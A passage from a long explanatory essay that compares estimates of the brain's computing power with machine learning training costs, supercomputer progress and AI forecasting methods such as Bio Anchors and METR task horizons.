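Moravec mentions a way to combine the ease of devising a fine-grained emulation with the lower computing needs of a coarse one. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can execute, and an optimising compiler also makes the program run faster. For example, it may have the processor calculate a sum only once when two parts of the program use it. Moravec imagined a compiler powerful enough to turn a neuron-level simulation of a brain into very efficient code with the same inputs and outputs, which might look like a traditional AI program. He thought this compiler would need superhuman mental power, though perhaps only of a narrow kind, because it would be solving the whole problem of AI by itself.

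Somebody would still have to specify which outputs the compiler must preserve. If it had to preserve every spike in the optic nerve to the millisecond, it couldn't replace the retina with detectors that update ten times a second. That replacement would require evidence that the rest of the brain, or the robot, would work equally well without the exact timing. If the compiler had to preserve only the behaviour of the whole brain, it could change everything in between, but it would face the same problem as a human designer in checking that the behaviour stayed the same.

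Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same outputs. This doesn't rule out Moravec's compiler, because a compiler can be limited to changes known to preserve a program's outputs. Ordinary compilers work this way, but they mostly remove wasted steps and rearrange the others. Turning a hundred simulated cells into an edge detector takes a completely different method, which ordinary compilers rarely produce.

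Researchers have done something similar for single neurons. According to Carlsmith, the deep network that imitated a detailed model of a pyramidal cell ran about 2,000 times faster than the model, and the later leaky memory model needs about a thousandth of the network's arithmetic. In both cases the researchers already had a fine-grained program that could produce as many examples as they needed. Both replacements closely match the detailed model on the kinds of input the researchers tested, but they could be wrong on other kinds.

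### Bostrom's thousand-neuron modules

Bostrom argued that anyone who can model a neuron and connect the models in a way that mirrors the brain will probably soon be able to replace modules of 1,000 neurons with something that takes less computing. This would reduce his estimate for the whole brain from 10^17 operations a second to Moravec's 10^14. Each module would need 10^6 operations a second instead of 10^9.

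Jonas and Kording's experiment counts against this, because they had complete knowledge of the 6502's parts and connections and still couldn't recover its design. But a working brain simulation would allow a test that they didn't try. An engineer could replace one module with a substitute that takes less computing, then check whether the rest of the simulated brain still behaved the same way. The engineer could also repeat the test thousands of times from the same starting state, which is impossible with a living animal.

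A human brain has about 10^8 such modules, far too many to redesign by hand. Moravec points out that the human genome has only a few billion bits, or a few dozen for each module, so most modules must start out from shared plans. This suggests that engineers might need to understand only a limited number of designs. But learning then changes each module differently. With 1,000 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron and one byte per synapse, a module stores about five million bytes, and its replacement has to preserve whatever part of that information matters. Replacing the modules would have to be largely automatic, which would make the process a version of Moravec's compiler.

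Bostrom expected a coarser emulation to reduce the memory needed by less than the computing. He thought a thousandfold reduction in the computing speed required would probably come with at least a tenfold reduction in memory. By his figures, storing every synapse takes 500 terabytes, so a tenfold reduction would still leave 50 terabytes. Memory and communication often limit large simulations more than arithmetic does, so the machine needed might shrink by much less than a factor of 1,000.

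Bostrom added that unless people can build these modules without building a whole brain first, the lower figure will apply only after human-level AI already exists. The first such machine would then need something like 10^17 operations a second, and 10^14 would be enough only for later ones. Engineers could replace the retina's edge-detecting tissue early, but they had the advantage of knowing what the retina is for. For the deeper parts of the brain, some researchers expect detailed work to come before simplification, as in the order Bostrom described. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that modellers may eventually learn what they can simplify by understanding the underlying mechanisms. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, suggested successfully simulating a simple nervous system and then simplifying the simulation step by step.

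### The three routes Moravec compared

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec asked which of three approaches would reach human-level performance first: programs that reason, simulations of neurons, or programs that perceive and control robots. He expected a combination to succeed, with the third approach, then the underdog, playing the largest part.

Reasoning programs have the coarsest grain. They do well on tasks whose steps people can explain. A few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add numbers better than a person, with none of the machinery a brain needs. The calculator was easy to devise because people had already written down the procedure for addition. Programs can also succeed with methods quite unlike ours. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1963 matched a fair human geometer by using large searches and arithmetic on coordinates instead of visual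 intuition.

Moravec doubted that this approach would extend to common sense or perception. We can't observe most of what our brains do when we recognise an object, so we can't write the steps down. Conscious reasoning also handles far less data, a few bits at a time, while billions of noisy neural signals are active underneath. Even Cyc, a project that had been encoding common-sense knowledge by hand since the 1980s, would at best capture what people can put into words.

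He expected simulations of whole animal nervous systems within decades, and thought they would greatly help neuroscience. But he didn't think they would be the first machines to match the human brain. He cites Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems and designed artificial ones, for the rule that it is usually easier to build a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to explain how an existing circuit does it. People who had copied a brain without understanding it would have little idea how to modify it. They would also need more computing power to simulate it at a fine grain, and would face ethical objections as their simulations approached human scale.

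Perception programs are coarser than neuron simulations but finer than reasoning programs, and Moravec favoured them partly because evolution had taken a similar path. Animals began with simple sensing and movement and acquired larger brains in stages, each of which had to work well enough for the animal to survive. No human-level intelligence that we know of has developed from conscious reasoning downwards or from a simulation of neurons. Moravec wanted the robot industry to develop in similar stages. The first robots would map a building and find their way around it, which he thought would take about a billion calculations a second. Household robots with ten times that computing power would follow. Later generations would learn from experience, then rehearse actions in a model of the world. The last would reason about that model using methods from traditional AI.

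This plan also addresses the difficulty of searching without a wiring diagram. Each generation of robots would be a starting point for the next, and customers would do the testing. Moravec expected trial and error to be enough when insight failed, because a robot that didn't work wouldn't sell. But customers only test whether a product is useful now. A design can be ideal for a vacuum cleaner but useless as a basis for anything more intelligent, and customers would have no reason to prefer one that could be developed further.

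## Has machine learning made coarse-grained programs easier to find?

Moravec thought that someone would have to devise the efficient programs, or that a robot industry would find them by trial and error. Most of the programs that now recognise pictures or write text came from training instead. A programmer writes a general-purpose network with adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. A training procedure then runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data into software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make. In Moravec's terms, training is an automated search of the solution space, and it needs no wiring diagram because it tests only the outputs.

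### How training finds an edge detector

A network with two weights is enough to show how this works. It takes a pair of pixels and outputs the left pixel times one weight plus the right pixel times the other. It should output 1 for an edge (left pixel 1, right pixel 0) and 0 for an evenly lit patch (both pixels 1). Both weights start at zero to keep the arithmetic simple. After each example, the training procedure multiplies the error by each pixel's brightness and adds half the result to that pixel's weight.

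| Example | Output | Error | Left weight afterwards | Right weight afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Edge | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
| Even | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.44 | −0.44 |

After 20 rounds of training on both examples, the weights are within 1% of +1 and −1. The program has learned to subtract the right pixel from the left without being explicitly programmed to do so.

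Nobody specifies what the early layers of a large network should output. Training has only the error in the final answer to work from, and must determine how much each weight contributed to it. Changing one weight at a time to measure its effect would take 60 million runs for a network with 60 million weights. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates all 60 million effects with about twice the computation of a single run. Each test therefore shows which way to change every part of the program at once, whereas the blind search in the earlier example could take 10^10 tests for a program with only ten parts.

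*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the network with 60 million weights. Its designers entered it in a 2012 competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A combination of several such networks won, leaving the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. At about the same time, a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet's designers replied that learning works better than programming for complicated tasks with many noisy cues, given enough data and computation.

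### Edge filters that nobody wrote

Training can find edge filters even without labels. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns:

patch ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …

Their program looked for patterns that met two goals. The sum had to be close to the original patch, and the description had to be sparse, meaning that only a few of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on could be far from zero. To enforce sparsity, the program added a penalty of log(1 + a²) for each amount, after scaling. One pattern with an amount of 2 has a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.6. Two patterns with amounts of about 1.41 each have the same total of squares but a combined penalty of 2 × log 3 ≈ 2.2, so the penalty favors using one pattern.

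The algorithm started with 192 random patterns and took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. For each patch, it worked out how much of each pattern to use to best reproduce it. After every 100 patches, it changed each pattern slightly to reduce the remaining errors. The patterns stopped changing after about 400,000 patches. By then, most were short strips of light and dark at a particular place, angle and scale, much like the stimuli that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. This makes sense because one strip can describe an edge that would otherwise take many pixels.

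Olshausen and Field's method learned edges from its training images rather than simply having them built in. It learned single pixels from artificial images made of isolated bright pixels, and gratings from images made of gratings. Principal components analysis, an older method that also preserves information but doesn't penalize using many patterns, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch.

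AlexNet, which was trained on labelled images, learned similar filters. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and after training most responded to stripes of a certain width and angle or to blobs of colour. The network was split across two graphics processors that exchanged data only at some layers. In every training run, whatever the random starting weights, the filters on one processor mostly ignored colour and those on the other mostly responded to it.

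The layout of a network influences what training finds. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites a 1986 study in which networks developed filters for particular angles even when their training images were random noise, so the statistics of natural scenes can't fully explain why networks learn such filters. A designer who chooses small filters and applies them across the whole image narrows the search before training begins.

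These filters resemble cells in the cortex more than Moravec's edge detectors, which imitate the centre-surround cells of the retina. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, produced both kinds of filter in one network. They trained it to recognise objects in small greyscale pictures, and treated its first two layers as a retina and the rest as a brain. When the retinal layers could send 32 values per pixel to the brain layers, the filters at the retina's output were mostly oriented strips. When the researchers reduced this to four or fewer, centre-surround filters appeared at the retina's output and oriented ones in the next layer. The oriented cells mostly added up the outputs of centre-surround cells lying along an edge, as the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for real brains.

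The number of layers in the "brain" also affected what the simulated retina did. With few layers, the retina extracted features that helped with the task and discarded more of the image. With more layers, its responses were closer to simple weighted sums and kept more of the image. Lindsey and colleagues predict that salamanders and frogs have retinas of the first kind, and that large animals such as primates mostly have the second. If they are right, the salamander network that gave 10^13 FLOP/s may be a poor guide to the human retina. But their evidence comes from a model that only classifies small pictures, and they point out that nobody has shown that its wiring matches the brain's.

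### What training leaves to be found

At this grain, though, people could already write the programs by hand. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on an analysis of millions of trained filters from all the layers of a type of image network. The filters fell into a few classes, which resembled blurred spots and the differences between neighbouring blurred spots. Vision researchers had derived these shapes mathematically long before. The network stayed almost as accurate when idealised versions replaced the learned filters.

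But in networks of this type, the filters contain only a small part of the weights that training has to set, because each layer also mixes the outputs of its filters. A layer with 384 channels and filters of 7 by 7 pixels has 49 × 384 ≈ 19,000 filter weights, but mixing every channel with every other takes at least 384 × 384 ≈ 147,000 more, and nobody has a short formula for those. Training is most useful above the edge-detector grain, where the designer doesn't know what the intermediate steps should be.

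Machine learning doesn't necessarily find programs that need little computing, either. The model retina with one output per pixel has 32 filters of 9 by 9 pixels in its first layer and one filter that combines their outputs in its second. Each final output takes 5,184 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 10^4 FLOP in total. That is a hundred times the 100 instructions that Moravec allowed for an edge detection. The two layers together cover a patch of 17 by 17 pixels. Where the retina's response is close to a weighted sum of those pixels, a single filter of that size could compute nearly the same output in about 580 operations. Lindsey and colleagues limited the number of signals leaving the model retina but didn't limit the arithmetic used to produce them.

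A program found by machine learning may still fail on inputs that nobody tested. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about ten bits, so the labels on AlexNet's 1.2 million training pictures supplied about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million weights. The researchers had to add shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and randomly switch off half the units in some layers during training, because otherwise the network did much worse on new pictures than on those it had seen.

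### Search cost against running cost

Training on one example takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, since backpropagation adds the equivalent of two more runs. The search cost is therefore roughly

3 × running cost × number of examples.

Judging by its layer sizes, AlexNet needs about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. It was trained on 1.2 million pictures, going through them about 90 times, so training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 3 × 10^8 times as much as classifying one picture. For ResNet-152, a later image network with 152 layers, Carlsmith gives about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and 10^19 to train the network, a billion times as much. If ResNet-152 classified ten images a second, about as fast as a person can recognise them, it would take three years to use as much computation as its training did.

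Learning by practice also takes many examples. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

The search takes much more computing for the largest language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The table compares this with the computing a brain would do in its first 20 years, for three estimates of the brain's speed.

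| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training ÷ this total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's median) | 6 × 10^23 | 800 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10^25 | 8 |

By Moravec's figure, training used thousands of times as much computing as a brain does in 20 years of growing up. The brain's way of learning isn't necessarily thousands of times better, because evolution had already shaped the child's brain, and the 20 years leave out that earlier search. A 20-year-old has also read about far fewer subjects than a language model's training text covers.

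The computing used in the search is easier to justify because a company only has to do the search once and can then run as many copies of the model as it likes. If a finished model needs 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a million copies would take about three years to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies can also train a smaller model on more text, which uses more computing in the search but less to run each copy.

### What a language model costs to run

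A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, known as the active parameters. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, has about 41 billion of them. A slightly larger model, with 50 billion, does one multiplication and one addition with each, or 10^11 FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, it needs

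2 × 50 × 10^9 × 50 = 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s,

or a twentieth of Moravec's 10^14. This leaves out the extra work of comparing each new token with the earlier text, which grows with the length of the document.

The choice of 50 tokens a second matters as much as the size of the model. People speak at only three or four tokens a second, and at that speed the model would need at most 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. But many models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. An answer that takes 10,000 tokens uses 10^15 FLOP, as much as a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s would use in ten seconds.

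Memory speed is again a tighter limit than arithmetic. If each weight takes one byte, a computer serving a single user must read 50 gigabytes for every token, or 2.5 × 10^12 bytes a second at 50 tokens a second. That is more than an A100 graphics processor can read, although the arithmetic would use only about half of the 10^13 ordinary operations it can do each second. Companies avoid this limit by serving many users at once, so the computer can use each weight several times after reading it.

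The model does only part of what a brain does, so the comparison doesn't show that Moravec's figure was 20 times too high. The model doesn't control a body, and the calculation doesn't include a continuous stream of images. Its weights also normally stay fixed after training, whereas a brain keeps learning. Updating the weights after every token would roughly triple the arithmetic, to 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is still below Moravec's 10^14. The harder problem is finding a way to keep learning new things without losing old ones.

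The model can't do some of the brain's work at all, and nobody knows how much more computing that work would need, if any. The comparison would support 10^14 if the model did exactly a twentieth of the brain's work, but that share is no easier to measure than image recognition's share of the visual cortex's work. The calculation does show that a program can write competently about a huge range of subjects with less computing than Moravec estimated for a whole brain.

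### Compact models of the visual cortex

If the first programs that training finds are wasteful, smaller ones may be able to perform the same task. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues tested this on networks that predict how neurons in an animal's visual cortex respond to images. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they used machine learning to compress an accurate model with millions of parameters into models that were thousands of times simpler and still predicted the responses accurately.

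Removing parameters doesn't always reduce computing by the same proportion, though. An image network applies each filter at many positions, so a few weights can account for most of the arithmetic. In AlexNet, the filter layers have about 4% of the weights but do about 92% of the multiplications. Removing all the other weights would shrink the network to about a twenty-fifth of its size but save only about 8% of the arithmetic. The savings would also be smaller if each neuron needed its own compact model, because the models couldn't share their early steps.

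*Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports a similar result for people. It used a full network, and versions of it compressed in several ways, to predict activity in brain scans of volunteers looking at images. In some visual areas, the compressed versions predicted activity better than the full network, and the best kind of compression differed from area to area. But each point in such a scan averages over many thousands of neurons, so the test provides little evidence about finer details.

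These results suggest that the size of the first successful network is a poor guide to the minimum size needed, as with the networks that imitated a single pyramidal cell. They also give some support to Moravec's idea of an optimising compiler for brains. Compression already simplifies models of parts of the visual system automatically, without superhuman mental power. Unlike an ordinary compiler, it can't guarantee that the small program will match the large one on every image. It also starts from a large network that somebody has already trained, so it reduces the computing needed to run a model but doesn't avoid the computing needed to find one.

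### How Moravec's preferred route fared

Moravec had expected robot perception and control to contribute most to human-level machines, and common sense to keep eluding reasoning programs.

Moravec was right about the programs he had in mind, whose rules people wrote by hand. But language models can now discuss almost any subject, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, and they didn't come from any of his three routes, which were traditional reasoning programs, copies of a brain's wiring, and a long line of robots. He was right to trust trial and error, but he expected most of it to happen in a market for household robots, and it has happened inside computers instead.

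Vision benefited from training early on. According to AlexNet's designers, image networks were close to human performance on still pictures by 2015. Robot control has been slower to benefit. Robot vacuum cleaners that map a home are now ordinary products, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it hadn't trained, though not reliably. Moravec expected a robot that could do most simple chores to follow the vacuum cleaner, but no such robot is a mass-market product yet.

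A likely reason is the supply of examples. AlexNet's designers described a large enough set of labelled pictures as the essential ingredient that had been missing. The internet already contained an enormous amount of text for language models, but nobody had a similar record of which motor commands fold a shirt. Robot makers have to collect such data by guiding real machines or running simulations, which may leave out the details that make a task hard. Many now begin with a network trained on text and images from the web, then teach it to control a robot. This nearly reverses the order Moravec expected, in which reasoning would build on robot perception.

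Some researchers doubt that language models lead to human-level ability. LeCun, whose earlier networks influenced AlexNet, argues that text contains too little about the physical world. He compares a model's training text with what a child sees in about 16,000 waking hours by the age of four. At 20 megabits a second from each eye, the child receives about 3 × 10^14 bytes. A model trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, at about four bytes each, receives about 8 × 10^13 bytes. The child receives several times as much data, although much of it is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next.

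Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, objects that language models mainly imitate what people have written and don't keep learning from the results of their own actions. But he has argued for years that learning and search work better than knowledge that people build in by hand. Companies have partly responded to both objections by training models on images as well as text, and by having them practise on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Physical skills and learning on the job are harder to train this way, because real actions take time and it is often unclear whether they have worked.

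## How have forecasts based on these estimates fared?

Forecasters turn these estimates into dates by assuming how fast computers will improve, so the choice of grain changes the date. By Bostrom's figures, simulating every neuron takes 10^17 operations a second, 1,000 times as many as Moravec's programs need. Ten doublings multiply a computer's speed by 1,024, so the finer grain adds about ten years to a forecast if speed doubles every 12 months, or 15 years if it doubles every 18.

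Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 would take six doublings, or six to nine years, and reaching 10^17 would take 16 doublings, or 16 to 24 years. His published dates are slightly later than this arithmetic gives.

### The fastest supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test in which they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The last column of the table shows when a machine first passed each speed on Linpack.

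| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected | Reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, using Moravec's figure | 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, every neuron | 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| 2008 roadmap, spiking network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2022 |
| 2008 roadmap, ion channels | 10^22 | 2033 | Not yet |
| 2008 roadmap, metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | Not yet |

Both of Bostrom's hardware forecasts were right. A postscript he added in 2000 was less accurate. At the time, progress seemed to be ahead of schedule, and IBM was planning a machine called Blue Gene that would do more than 10^15 operations a second by about 2005. By October 2005, Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, and no machine passed 10^15 until 2008.

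The roadmap missed its first date by three years because it expected supercomputers to keep getting ten times faster every 3.7 years. Since 2008 a tenfold gain has taken 5.4 years on average, and progress has recently been slower than that. The fastest machine in 2022, Frontier in the United States, ran at 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The fastest in 2026, LineShine in China, runs at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, only twice as fast (TOP500, 2026). At the average pace since 2008, the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2046 and 10^25 in about 2062.

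The roadmap's table gives these dates for a computer costing $1 million, but they don't match the roadmap's own prices. It lists a 2008 machine with 10^15 FLOP/s at about $100 million, so $1 million would have bought 10^13 FLOP/s. At a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, $1 million wouldn't buy 10^18 FLOP/s until late 2026. The 2019 date makes sense only for the most expensive machines, and their prices have risen, with Frontier costing about $600 million.

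Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and used 14,000 GPUs. It calls this the closest thing so far to a true model of a human brain, though no brain model yet has all the components that an emulation needs.

### Which speed counts?

Linpack makes a computer look unusually fast because the program can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. TOP500 also publishes results for the HPCG test, which spends much more time fetching numbers. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists the American machine El Capitan at 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s on this test, about 1% of its Linpack speed. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that ran the mouse cortex simulation, has a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed but is almost as fast on HPCG. LineShine now holds the HPCG record with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s,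 according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

Like HPCG, a program that simulates spiking neurons spends most of its time fetching numbers, so HPCG is probably the better guide to its speed. On HPCG, supercomputers passed Moravec's 10^14 long ago, but none has reached Bostrom's 10^17, which he expected by 2024 at the latest.

Lower precision changes the result in the other direction. If 8-bit or 16-bit numbers are good enough for a brain, as Carlsmith guesses, 64-bit speed understates what the machines can do. Summit, the first machine past 10^17 on Linpack, ran a genetics program at more than 10^18 operations a second in mixed precision in 2018, a year before the roadmap's date. LineShine gains less than most machines from lower precision. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that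 it runs only 3.6 times faster in mixed precision, because it has no GPUs or other accelerators.

The list also leaves out most new hardware, which now goes to AI data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an Epoch AI count in which the two largest sites together have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. An H100 is an Nvidia GPU that does about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so the two sites can do about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, roughly a thousand times LineShine's Linpack speed. All the sites in the count together have the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is more than the roadmap's figure for ion channels.

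This doesn't mean the roadmap's 2033 forecast came true early. A detailed neuron model needs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does only about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and that brings the total down to 10^21 FLOP/s. The GPUs are also spread over dozens of sites, too far apart to exchange spikes every millisecond.

### Human-level power for $1,000

Moravec thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when millions of people were available, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

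In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1997 dollars. The card's rated speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so by that measure Moravec was right with five years to spare. The graphics card is a fairer comparison than an ordinary desktop processor, because it is built to repeat one short routine across an image, as Moravec's edge detectors do. A desktop processor executes only a few hundred billion instructions a second, which is hundreds of times too few to meet the forecast.

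He was wrong about memory. His ratio of one megabyte for each MIPS would give the card 100 million megabytes, but it has 32,000, about 1/3,000 of that.

### Did human-level AI follow?

In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines that fast, so his prediction had not failed. Researchers had such machines by 2017, when Nvidia released the V100. Bostrom had also guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about how brains learn by about 2012. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Moravec expected machines to match people at everything by about the middle of the century.

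Moravec argued, however, that AI improves at the same pace as the computers its researchers use. From 1960 to 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding had fallen, and researchers had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

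Moravec used chess as a comparison. Computer companies liked the publicity and kept lending chess programmers their best machines, so the freeze did not affect chess programs. They improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997. Moravec attributes this to a handful of good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could examine.

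The obvious objection is that a fast computer is useless without a program. Moravec's adviser McCarthy took much the same view, and Moravec's history can't rule it out, because algorithms and hardware were improving in the same years. A 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured progress in algorithms and hardware separately. In 2019, training a network to recognise pictures as well as AlexNet did in 2012 took 44 times less computation than training AlexNet had. Doubling hardware speed every two years would have given only an elevenfold gain over the same period.

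But researchers often need powerful hardware to find better software. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well, and he looked to the brain for better learning rules. Backpropagation did scale once researchers had far more computing power and data.

The early forecasts mostly counted the computing needed to run a finished program, not to train it. Blue Gene/L could do more operations a second than Moravec thought a brain needs, but even at full speed it would have taken 60,000 years to train Grok 4. LineShine would take about seven years. Moravec wrote that factories might train robots' programs on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the computers in the robots, but he didn't account for training in the date he forecast.

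### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did include it in a 2020 draft report usually called "Bio Anchors". According to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, the report estimates how much computation it would take, using the algorithms of 2020, to develop a "transformative" model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It makes this estimate in six ways, each based on something in biology.

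The simplest forecast is based on how much computation a brain does in a human lifetime. At Carlsmith's median estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does 10^24 FLOP in its first 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. That is only ten times the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. But a machine may learn much less efficiently than a child. If it needs 300 times as much computation, the total is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train Grok 4.

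Three of the other estimates assume a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, then calculate how much training it would need. The result depends heavily on how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance. If it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 attempts, training takes 10^29 FLOP when each attempt lasts one second, and 3,600 times as much when each lasts an hour. The largest of the six estimates adds up the computation in the brains of all the animals that ever lived, on the grounds that evolution used that much to produce humans.

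Cotra weighted each estimate and compared the combined result with a projection of the amount of training that companies would be able to afford. The projection covered spending on AI, the price of computing, and progress in algorithms. The median date at which companies could afford the required training was around 2050.

The grain of the brain estimate matters less here than it did for Bostrom. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's assumptions made "effective compute", the product of all three parts, grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a brain estimate 1,000 times higher delays the forecast date by about five and a half years, or somewhat longer if a larger network also needs more training.

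### What Cotra got wrong

The same review compares her assumptions with figures that Epoch AI collected between 2020 and 2025. She was close on spending and the price of computing. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but by Epoch's figures their efficiency tripled each year, a 200% gain. That brought the growth of effective compute to 10.7-fold a year. In the model, effective compute has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at Epoch's.

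Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's paper, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by half every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She expected slower progress on a transformative model, because nobody could measure progress towards it directly. But matching AlexNet was by then an easy target, and algorithms seem to improve faster on harder problems that people have only begun to work on.

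She moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. A year later Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

Some critics rejected the whole approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, didn't trust the biological comparisons and expected some new method to make them irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such method has appeared and that progress has mostly come from more computing, as Cotra assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a seemingly complicated model depended on one or two rough guesses. He mainly meant the price of computing, but he also doubted the figure for algorithms, which turned out to be the one that mattered.

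*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that David Roodman's review mainly criticised the "ecumenical" approach of Cotra's report, which uses a weighted mixture of six estimates. Mixing them makes sense if they are rival theories and one of them is right, but it doesn't make a wrong theory more informative. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, reader David Schneider-Joseph questions Cotra's judgement that machines are about 300 times worse than brains. She based it partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which has little to do with how good machine learning was in 2020. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* thinks it was a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats at all.

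Nostalgebraist's objection has held up best. According to the review itself, dropping every estimate except the one for a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days barely changes the date. Nobody can check yet whether the date is right, though, and the argument that 2050 is twenty years too late relies on current expectations, which could also be wrong.

### What forecasters use now

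Many of the most discussed forecasts of 2026 rest on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, uses a doubling time of four to four and a half months for this length.

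The arithmetic resembles Bostrom's, but with hours of work instead of operations per second. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times METR's figure, so it is a little over three doublings away, or about 14 months. AI would reach three-month tasks another six or seven months after that.

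This method avoids having to decide which details of a neuron matter, and it can be checked against new models every few months. But its endpoint is still a guess, much as Bostrom's figure for the brain's computing power was. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and success on tidy, self-contained tasks may not carry over to a real job.

Brain estimates are still used in models descended from Cotra's, including the one that gave Crox 2030, and in forecasts of brain emulation itself. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated thousands of futures, each with a randomly chosen level of detail, usually close to that of ion channels, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He found a significant chance of an emulation before 2064, if emulation is possible at all. In most of the futures where it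 came early, a coarser grain was enough.
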